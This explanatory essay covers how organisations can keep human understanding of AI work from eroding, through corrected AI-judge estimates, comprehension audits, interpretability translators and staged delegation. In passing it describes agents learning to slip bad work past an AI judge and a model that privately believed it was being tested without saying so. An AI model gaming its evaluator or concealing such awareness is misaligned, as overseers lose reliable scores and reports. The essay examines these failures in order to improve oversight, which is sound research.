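An AI developer that runs or pays for its own evaluations has much the same conflict of interest as a rating agency. It can also publish only the benchmarks on which its model does best, much as issuers shopped for ratings. If a law or a purchasing rule accepts a particular score, buyers have less reason to test the system themselves, and the pension funds' guidelines suggest that buyers can keep relying on the score even after the law changes. Thousands of securities failed together because they depended on the same house prices, and a fault that several AI judges all miss could likewise affect every product they approved.

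But lenders have a great advantage over people who evaluate AI. A borrower who stops paying leaves a dated record of the unpaid amount, so anyone can eventually compare ratings with results. People may never discover a security hole in AI-written code, or learn which evaluation missed it.

Understanding was also easier to rebuild in finance than it would be with AI-written code. A mortgage is a simple contract that an analyst can read, and by 2014 several central banks required data on each loan behind the securities they accepted as collateral. An engineer with a million lines of AI-written code has no such simple unit to start from.

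Mortgages don't change in response to a rating. The banks that packaged them adapted to the ratings, but they needed time to design and sell new securities, whereas an AI model can adapt to its evaluator during training.

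## Breaking the loop with better measurement

A lender can check its predictions against its record of defaults, but a team that relies on an AI judge has no such record and has to create one. The simplest way is to have people carefully judge a few randomly chosen outputs, called a ground-truth sample, and compare their verdicts with the AI's.

### Correcting an AI judge

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a few careful judgments with a great many cheap ones. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, then

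corrected pass rate = average AI verdict on all outputs + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on the sample

The last term estimates how much too lenient or too strict the judge is.

Suppose the judge passes 92% of 10,000 outputs. People check a random 200 and find that it wrongly passed 16 of them (8%) and wrongly failed 2 (1%). The average difference is (2 − 16)/200, or −7%, so the corrected pass rate is 85%. The 95% margin of error is

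1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 200 + variance of the AI verdicts / 10,000)

The variances are 0.09 − 0.07² = 0.0851 and 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736, so the margin is 4.1 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the 200 checks, so running the judge on another million outputs would hardly reduce it.

Without the correction, the team would have reported 92%, give or take half a point. With only the human checks, it would have reported 85%, give or take 4.9 points. The AI judge adds about as much precision as 95 more human checks. It adds so little because it passed 16 of the 30 bad outputs, even though it agreed with people on 91% of the sample.

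A useless judge can make the estimate worse. If its verdicts were coin tosses, the margin would grow to 8.6 points, and the team would do better to ignore them. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting the weight given to the AI verdicts, so that those from a useless judge get almost none.

The correction also requires the judge's verdicts to be independent of the checked cases, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. If a team rewrites its judge's instructions until the judge agrees with people on those 200 outputs, it needs a new sample to find out how good the judge is.

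### When the sample is out of date

Human checks are expensive, so a team may be tempted to keep using an old sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that prediction-powered inference then goes wrong if the quality of the work has changed. They recommend an older formula:

true pass rate = (AI pass rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and b is the share of bad outputs that it fails. In the example, a is 168/170 and b is 14/30. The formula works as long as these two shares stay the same, which is reasonable to assume if the team keeps the same judge and instructions.

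But the shares won't stay the same if the agents get better at passing. The table applies both corrections, using the old sample, to two changes:

| | True pass rate | AI pass rate | Prediction-powered estimate | Lee and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When people checked the sample | 85% | 92% | 85% | 85% |
| The work gets worse | 70% | 85% | 78% | 70% |
| Agents get more bad work past the judge | 85% | 98% | 91% | 98% |

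Lee and colleagues' formula gives the right answer when the work gets worse, but not when agents learn to exploit the judge. In the last row, the judge passes 14 of every 15 bad outputs, but the formula still uses a catch rate of almost half. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and no formula can correct for it from old data. The team has to check new outputs whenever the agents have had a chance to adapt.

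The formula also has a wider margin, almost 7 points in the original example, which is worse than using the human checks alone. Lee and colleagues found the same with real judges. They tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. In every case, the human votes alone would have given a more precise estimate than the corrected judge. On an easier benchmark, a fairly small model was already good enough to help. They calculate that a judge that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad work helps only if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. Teams whose work mostly passes, as in the example, would need a better judge.

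*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small samples make corrections unstable, and that its own diagnostic checks would miss a mismatch between the sample and the outputs the team wants to judge.

### When the people checking are wrong

All these corrections treat the human verdicts as correct. Lee and colleagues say so in a footnote, and *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which proposes another way to correct AI judges, acknowledges that its method inherits the limitations of its human labels. This is the central problem for the feedback loop, because people are supposed to be losing the ability to judge outputs correctly.

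Suppose the true pass rate stays at 85%, but the people checking the sample gradually stop noticing the 16 bad outputs that the AI judge missed:

| Of the judge's 16 missed faults, people notice | Corrected pass rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85% | 4.1 |
| 8 | 89% | 3.1 |
| 0 | 93% | 1.5 |

As people lose understanding, they agree with the AI more often, which makes the estimate more favorable and more precise. By the second row, the range no longer includes the true rate. A manager would probably read the growing agreement as evidence that the judge had improved.

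The team can guard against this by hiding outputs with known faults among the ones people check. If the checkers find 18 of 20 planted faults one year and 11 of 20 the next, the sample has become less trustworthy, whatever the corrected pass rate is. But somebody has to think of the faults to plant, so this method can't reveal that everyone has stopped noticing a certain kind of fault.

### Waiting, holding back and using several measures

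Faults that nobody could see at first can show up later. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal for AI laboratories to review their defects in retrospect, recording how serious each one was, how long it took to find, and who or what had reviewed the work. These checks don't depend on anyone's judgment at the time of approval, but their results come late. If serious faults take six months to appear and the team changes its coding model every two months, the first results will be about a model three versions old.

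Delayed checks are therefore most useful for showing which quick measures can be trusted. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects, which found that participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. Doctors watch the adenoma detection rate for a similar reason. But this kind of link may not hold once people start optimizing the quick measure, so researchers have to keep checking it.

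A measure can stay informative for longer if nobody is trying to improve their score on it. The comparison of bank measures before 2008 suggested this, since the leverage ratio seems to have worked best where regulators were not enforcing it. AI developers can hold back some tests and never train their systems on them.

Even then, a held-back test becomes slightly less reliable with each use. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a program, each with a true pass rate of 85%, and keeps whichever does best on a held-back test of 200 cases. The winner will score nearly 90% on average, and the excess over 85% is luck. The test therefore works much better as a final check on one version the team has already chosen than as a way to choose among many.

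Adding measures helps only to the extent that they miss different faults. Suppose three measures each catch 60% of faults. If they err independently, only 6% of faults get past all three. But if none of them can detect 20% of the faults, and each independently catches 75% of the rest, 21% get through, and adding more measures with the same blind spot could not bring this below 20%. Buckmann and colleagues' bank measures are closer to the first case, while Hossain and colleagues' AI judges are closer to the second.

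Random samples also tend to miss rare failures. If one output in 1,000 has a dangerous fault, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including at least one. Schwettmann's *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes an approach used at the research organization Transluce, which trains AI agents to search for situations that make a model misbehave. One of its tools turns a plain description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, into a detailed rubric for recognizing it. Human experts can check the rubric, which takes much less reading than checking thousands of conversations. The search finds only behaviours that somebody thought to describe, and it doesn't show how often they occur in real use, so random samples are still needed alongside it.

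### Asking people to explain their work

All the measures described so far are of the quality of the work. An organization could also measure how well its people understand the work, which would show whether their judgments of it can still be trusted.

Better measurement would first require deciding how much understanding is enough. *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person above it can find errors in plausible output, rebuild the reasoning behind a result under time pressure, and recognize when to stop and call for help. Strength in one of these abilities can't make up for weakness in another. Software engineers, for example, would not need to remember syntax, but they would need to know what the code assumes and how it can fail.

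Lin and colleagues want organizations to test people's understanding without AI assistance, because an explanation given with the tool's help doesn't show that the person could manage without it. Engineers might diagnose deliberately planted bugs or trace the causes of a past incident. An engineer whose understanding falls below the threshold would typically hand a bug back to the AI.

They argue that oversight collapses suddenly below a threshold, but they have no experiment that locates one. Huang and colleagues' model of checking allows for either a gradual or a sudden collapse. If oversight worsens gradually as understanding declines, an organization can still set a minimum level of understanding, but it will have to choose that level by deciding how much risk to accept, and a team just above the minimum will be hardly safer than one just below it.

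Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea into a comprehension audit, a procedure for AI laboratories. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the laboratory trains its models. The people who directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, however much an AI did, and it may include hundreds of code changes. They meet the auditors for up to about ninety minutes and explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display information but not to work out answers.

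The auditors expect different depths of understanding for different subjects:

| Tier | What the contributors must show | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Thorough understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, how they did the work |
| Familiarity | Good familiarity and appropriate diligence | Key findings, analysis of results |
| Limited | No more than the industry generally knows | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour |

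In the limited tier, contributors have to explain only what they built and what they found, not why a model behaves as it does. This addresses the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI models.

A contribution passes if at least one contributor can adequately answer each question on the deep subjects and at least one can show due consideration on the others. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if a gap is in a less important part or was caused by a colleague's departure. A single critical gap is enough to fail it. The laboratory must then stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that people have closed the gap. A unit that keeps failing loses its permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay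 in force during the appeal.

Teams are graded on understanding rather than on being right. In one of the paper's two fictional examples, a team takes a shortcut under deadline pressure but still passes because it understands the part it chose to leave for later. In the other, a team answers questions about the overall architecture well but fails on a follow-up question.

Letting one person answer for each subject is realistic, but a team could pass an audit and lose its only expert on the billing code the next day. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) sets a higher standard for collective understanding, which includes being able to combine members' expertise and renew it when membership changes. When an expert on an important system leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give the remaining members about two months to learn what that person knew if they want to keep building on the system.

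Bloomfield proposes a written alternative for safety-critical engineering. Each participant in a decision would write a "Personal Understanding Statement" describing their understanding of the system, which others could then challenge. A separate document would justify why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. Written statements take less time than meetings and reach more people, but an AI can write them too, so their value depends on whether anyone challenges them.

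### How many audits, and how much work

If a share f of contributions would fail and the auditors pick n at random, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Solving for n gives the number of audits in Bodkin and colleagues' table:

n = ln(1 − chance of detection) / ln(1 − f), rounded up

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance | 99% chance |
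|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

At a 25% failure rate, 16 audits give just under a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, and 17 give more than 99%. Even if the auditors recognized only half of the failures, 17 audits would still have about a 90% chance of finding one.

But detecting a failure is much easier than measuring a trend. If all 17 contributions pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level. And if the rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the expected number of failures rises only from 1.7 to 3.4, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To find out whether understanding was falling, a laboratory would have to combine several quarters of results, or count the smaller gaps auditors find in contributions that pass.

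The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. In practice, they would probably cluster in teams with the same habits, so auditors should spread their random picks across teams.

For a pilot, Bodkin and colleagues suggest 22 audits by two full-time auditors over three months. They estimate that these would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and only 150 hours of laboratory staff's time. Finding auditors is harder than providing the staff time, because auditors need the same expertise as the people they question, and the few organizations that could supply them are new.

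### How the audits could go wrong

Contributors might cram for an audit, so the auditors prepare in secret, give short notice, ask unscripted follow-up questions and look for evidence of what people understood when they approved the work. Cramming is also less of a problem than it seems, because someone who learns the code to explain it then understands it, at least for a while. But a team could wait and learn only the contributions that auditors select. If auditors choose 17 of 500 contributions in a quarter, a team that understands none of its work has a 97% chance of not having to cram for any given contribution. The consequences of failing an audit therefore have to be serious enough to make up for the small chance of being selected.

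Some evidence suggests that the threat could work. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more and deferred to it less. However, those people had far less to check than AI coding agents produce, and people can't check everything when there is too much to read, even if they want to.

The auditors might themselves rely on AI. Bodkin and colleagues let them use it to learn about a contribution, but require them to run the meeting and decide the grade from their own understanding. The review board is supposed to watch for auditors who depend on AI too much. It will have to look closely, since an auditor can ask AI-written questions fluently without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. In the long run, the audits also depend on people who learned the work by doing it, and the loop could leave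 fewer of them.

A pass could also become another proxy. Lin and colleagues list ways that checks of understanding turn into box-ticking, and two seem particularly likely here. People may learn formulaic answers that satisfy the questioner, and an organization that rewards speed will treat the exercise as a burden. Bodkin and colleagues want audits to be blameless, with no effect on anyone's performance review. But a failure can stop a unit's releases, and coworkers will know whose answer caused it. Auditors may feel pressure too, especially if the laboratory pays them or decides how much access they get.

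Pressure on a measure does little harm when the easiest way to score well is to do what people wanted. An audit by oral exam, with unpredictable questions, comes closer to this than a count of review comments, which anyone can raise by writing more comments. How close it comes is unknown, because no laboratory had piloted such audits when Bodkin and colleagues proposed them in October 2026. Their pilot would test whether auditors agree at least 90% of the time, but not whether a pass predicts anything useful. To find that out, researchers would have to follow the audited contributions and see whether those that failed the audit went on to cause more trouble or took longer to fix.

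### Translating a model's internal activity into text

By design, the audits don't cover why an AI model behaves as it does. Interpretability researchers try to explain this by examining the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while producing an answer. If people could interpret these numbers directly, they would depend less on scores and on what the model writes about itself.

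Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim at a full account of the mechanisms inside a model. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers have monitored models by reading their written reasoning, a convenient proxy that is getting worse as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A talk on that change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recommends judging the research by testable proxy tasks. Interpretability might have freed people from relying on proxies, but its researchers now use proxies to measure their own progress,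 which is surely better than not measuring it at all.

One promising tool translates activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two AI models together. One describes an activation in text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The closer the reconstruction, the higher the reward. The hope is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain what the activation represents.

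Nothing in this training rewards descriptions for being true, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much that matters, using a small open model. The translator normally starts by learning from another AI's guesses about what the model might be thinking. When the researchers started it from implausible statements instead, 99.3% of its statements were implausible, yet it reconstructed the activations almost as well. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that the text is right. Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts such translators for several open models, warns that their descriptions can be made up and asks researchers for ways to evaluate them that aren't easy to game.

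Ordinary translators do better than the one in this experiment, which was sabotaged on purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed their main case studies with other methods. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

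How people use the translations determines whether they restore understanding. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the translations helped researchers find the training data responsible. The researchers could then check without the translator whether that data was the cause, and they had learned something about how such faults arise, which fits the definition of understanding used here.

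A monitor that reads the translations and raises an alarm may catch problems that nothing else would, but the people who respond don't necessarily understand the model any better than before. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases production monitors on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. For the people responding to an alarm, the translated text is another proxy, and a persuasive one because it reads like an explanation. It may also share the model's blind spots, since both halves of the translator start as copies of the model they translate. If developers trained models to avoid alarms, they would be optimizing this proxy too.

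The benchmark results don't show which use will dominate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the translations help AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, but not that they help people understand one. Researchers could test whether they help people by having two groups of engineers study a model, one with the translations and the other with only the model's outputs. Both groups would then predict, without any tools, how the model behaves in new situations. If the first group predicted no better, the translations would have added little to their understanding.

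## Breaking the loop with slower delegation and continued practice

With better measurement, a team can see that its understanding is falling, but somebody still has to relearn what was lost. The team can also try to prevent this loss. It can delegate later, so that people have more skill when they start to rely on a machine. It can delegate in stages, so that the machine's apparent success is less likely to lead to further reliance on it. Or it can keep people practising after they delegate, so that they lose less understanding as they rely on the machine.

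### Practice before delegation

In Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill and delegation, early practice can determine whether a person becomes dependent on AI. Their standard AI has a skill of 0.5. In numerical solutions of their equations, a person with a skill of 0.3 becomes dependent if they start by delegating more than about 15% of their tasks. At a skill of 0.4, the limit is about 24%. So someone with a skill of 0.3 who wants to delegate a fifth of their work will lose their skill if they start immediately, but keep it if they first work alone until they reach 0.4. They can then start delegating while the AI is still better than they are, after about half the time it would take to match it.

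This works less well with a strong AI. If the AI's skill is 0.9, even an equally skilled person can safely delegate only 5% of their work. Someone who wants to delegate 20% would first have to become better than the AI, which would leave them little reason to use it.

Some employers already delay access to AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) mentions rules that require people to handle a minimum number of cases before they get AI, and reports that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. The number of cases is only a proxy for skill, though, and a test without AI would come closer to measuring what matters in the model.

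### Slow to delegate, quick to take work back

Huang and Vishnoi also study people who cut their delegation faster than usual once they do better than the AI. The table compares this with adjusting more slowly in both directions. It gives the highest share of work that a person can delegate at the start without becoming dependent:

| Skill at the start | Standard example | Adjusts half as fast in both directions | Takes work back twice as fast |
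|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 21% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 45% | 63% |

Taking work back faster helps only people who start out better than the AI, because nobody else sees a reason to do so. Adjusting slowly helps less skilled people, who get more practice before they hand over more, but it hurts skilled people, who go on delegating work they do better themselves. The best rule in this model is therefore to increase delegation slowly and reduce it quickly. This rule still requires people to see who does better, so it could fail if a score is inflated.

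An organization can also make delegation less convenient, for example by asking for a written justification. Huang and Vishnoi model this as a penalty that people add to the AI's error when they decide how much to delegate. The standard AI has an error of 0.25, and a penalty of 0.11 makes people treat it as if its skill were 0.4. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 35% of their work would then keep their skill instead of losing it all. But making people treat an AI with a skill of 0.9 as if it were the standard one takes a penalty of 0.24, which is 24 times the better AI's actual error. People would surely try to get around a requirement that inconvenient.

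### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying staged delegation in medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes initial prescriptions for acne. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterward for patients 101 to 500, and then check a weekly sample. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) runs for 12 months from launch. It forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service and specifies that the state is not endorsing the technology. The pilot began in October 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

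Earlier pilots in Utah let AI renew existing prescriptions. In the pilot described in Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, then about 10% of later ones at random. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* sets out rules for another company, Legion, including pass marks. Physicians review the first 250 decisions before the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 99%. After that, random samples are reviewed monthly.

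The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wanted the state to suspend Doctronic's AI prescription-renewal pilot, warning that patients who get refills without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI has to pass complex cases and conflicting information to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician. This safeguard works only if somebody notices that a case is difficult. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review becomes occasional once the first stage ends. The programme is still growing. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

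### What approval counts can show

Legion's pass marks are strict if the physicians are careful. To pass the first stage, the AI can have at most four disagreements in 250 cases. If it is wrong in 4% of cases, it has only about a 3% chance of passing when physicians catch every error, but an 89% chance when they catch a quarter of the errors. We therefore can't tell from a high approval rate alone whether the AI is good or the reviewers have stopped noticing its mistakes.

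Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviews take. If reviewers spend less and less time on each case while their approval rate stays the same, they may have stopped looking closely, or they may have become faster with experience. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a case open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that Goodhart's law applies to it.

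A better check, which Mitchell and colleagues also propose, is to have physicians record their own decision before they see the AI's. Agreement then means two separate judgments matched. Deciding first also gives physicians practice, which approving a finished prescription hardly does. Adding some cases with known errors would show whether their judgment was still good.

Utah's stages test whether the AI is safe enough, and if it is, reducing the number of reviews makes sense. But the stages do not maintain physicians' skills. For acne this may not matter yet, because physicians still treat acne patients outside the pilot. If AI took over most first prescriptions, however, the people checking the weekly sample would gradually lose the practice they need to check it well.

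### Pilots who fly by hand

The US Federal Aviation Administration warned in a 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, that constant use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. The agency encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when the workload is low.

This was advice, and it's unclear how much practice it led to. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to tell how often airline pilots flew by hand.

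Flying by hand may also exercise the wrong skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

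The study was small and didn't follow pilots over time, so it can't show how quickly any skill fades. But the weaker skills were the ones most closely tied to understanding. A pilot who takes the controls for a few minutes while the computer still handles navigation gets little practice at those skills. Software teams could make the same mistake by having engineers write small functions by hand when they need to practise tracing a fault through a large system.

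### How much practice is enough

Huang and Vishnoi's equations also imply how much skill people would keep if they had to do a fixed share of their tasks by hand and delegated the rest. In the standard example, a person who does a fifth of the tasks by hand ends up with a skill of only 0.11. If the required share is more than two thirds, the dependent outcome disappears, because people eventually outperform the AI and take back the rest of the work. With an AI whose skill is 0.9, the threshold is about 95%.

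These figures assume that skills fade quickly. If they faded a quarter as fast, doing a fifth of the tasks by hand would be enough to keep skill at 0.33. The model also treats every task as equally good practice, but an hour in a simulator with a failed instrument probably teaches a pilot more than an hour of calm flying. Well-designed exercises could preserve more skill than the model predicts.

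Lambiotte's population model distinguishes preventing dependence from reversing it. In the main example, if AI-assisted work is worth 40% as much as expert work, a fully dependent population stays dependent. But if training doubled the speed of relearning, a few people who stopped using AI could lead the rest to stop too.

Slowing the loss of skills makes it harder for a temporary AI advantage to cause lasting dependence, but this helps only while people still have some of those skills. Regular practice therefore makes more sense before people become dependent, and intensive retraining afterwards.

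Who keeps the skills also matters. In one of Lambiotte's examples, 70% of people use AI, and skill held by someone who works without it contributes about three times as much to a return to independent work as the same skill held by an AI user, whose skill is fading. An organization might therefore do better to keep a few people working entirely without AI than to give everyone a little practice, as long as colleagues can see how well those few do.

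### What a firm will pay for

Employers may not want to pay for this practice. Singh and colleagues model a firm whose AI does better work than its employees but sometimes fails, in which case an employee has to do the task alone. Over two periods, the firm chooses how closely to involve each employee, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Involvement lowers output while the AI is working, but preserves skill for when it fails. To keep an employee's skill constant, the firm needs an involvement of

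h = γ / (γ + φπ)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is how quickly skills fade and φ is how quickly people learn. With γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, values that the paper uses in its illustrations:

| Chance that the AI fails | Involvement needed to maintain skill |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.86 |
| 1% | 0.98 |

As failures become rarer, employees learn less from them and need more involvement to maintain their skill, but the firm has less reason to pay for that involvement. In the paper's main example, the firm expects the AI to fail 35% of the time in the second period and invests in its least skilled employees, who are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. Under the same equations, if the firm expected a 30% failure rate, it would not invest in any of the employees the model covers.

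Employees who can change jobs complicate this. Singh and colleagues assume that firms pay standard wages and so compete by offering work that builds skills. That can shift a firm's investment from the least skilled employees to those just below the AI's level. This shift helps the firm keep its best people but does little for beginners. If employees care only weakly about building skills, the firm invests less than it would if they couldn't leave. In one example with two identical firms, one fully involves its employees and the other doesn't involve them at all. The second firm earns more per employee, 7.73 against 7.47, because it benefits from the skills the first one developed.

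The model has not been fitted to data, and its AI fails only in obvious ways. In practice, employees also have to notice when an AI that seems to be working is wrong. That makes their skill more valuable than it is in the model, although a firm that never learns of the hidden errors won't see that value.

### Delays in AI development

AI developers face a similar decision when a new model could help build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make models more capable. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

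The delay looks nearly useless for postponing dangerous capabilities, but the feedback loop depends more on whether people understand their current systems better by the time the next one arrives. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20% of their work is safe with an AI whose skill is 0.5, but would become dependent if they immediately got one whose skill is 0.7. If the stronger AI arrives late enough, they have time to build up their skill and take back some work. A person who already delegates 40% is past the tipping point even with the weaker AI, so they would only lose more skill during a delay.

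Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during the 14 days, so the wait doesn't by itself give them practice or improve their understanding. They could use the time to study what earlier models built for them and to run comprehension audits. Based on Bodkin and colleagues' estimates, two full-time auditors could complete about three audits in 14 days and ten in six weeks. If a quarter of the laboratory's contributions would fail an audit, three audits would have a 58% chance of finding a failure and ten would have a 94% chance.

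### Lost benefits and faster competitors

Practice can considerably worsen results when the AI is much better than the person. In Huang and Vishnoi's terms, an AI with a skill of 0.9 has an average error of 0.01, and a person with a skill of 0.6 has one of 0.16. If the person does a fifth of the tasks, the overall error rises to 0.04, four times that of the AI alone. In medicine, some patients would get worse treatment so that their doctors could stay in practice, and introducing AI slowly would leave others waiting for care.

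But people can practise without making results worse. Pilots use simulators, and engineers can look for the cause of an old fault that somebody has already fixed. A physician who decides before seeing the AI's answer can still use that answer if it is better. These exercises take working time, so people may skip them if they can. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so voluntary practice would probably decline just when the AI seemed most reliable.

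The harder objection is that a careful organization may lose to one that doesn't slow down, like the firm whose trained employees went to a competitor. A rule that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage. An aviation regulator can require practice at all the airlines it oversees, but no regulator oversees every AI developer in the world. A developer acting alone could still wait six weeks and stay ahead if it had a three-month lead, but not if it had a one-month lead. Requiring staff to practise would usually delay a developer less than stopping work would, so competition is a weaker argument against practice than against long delays.
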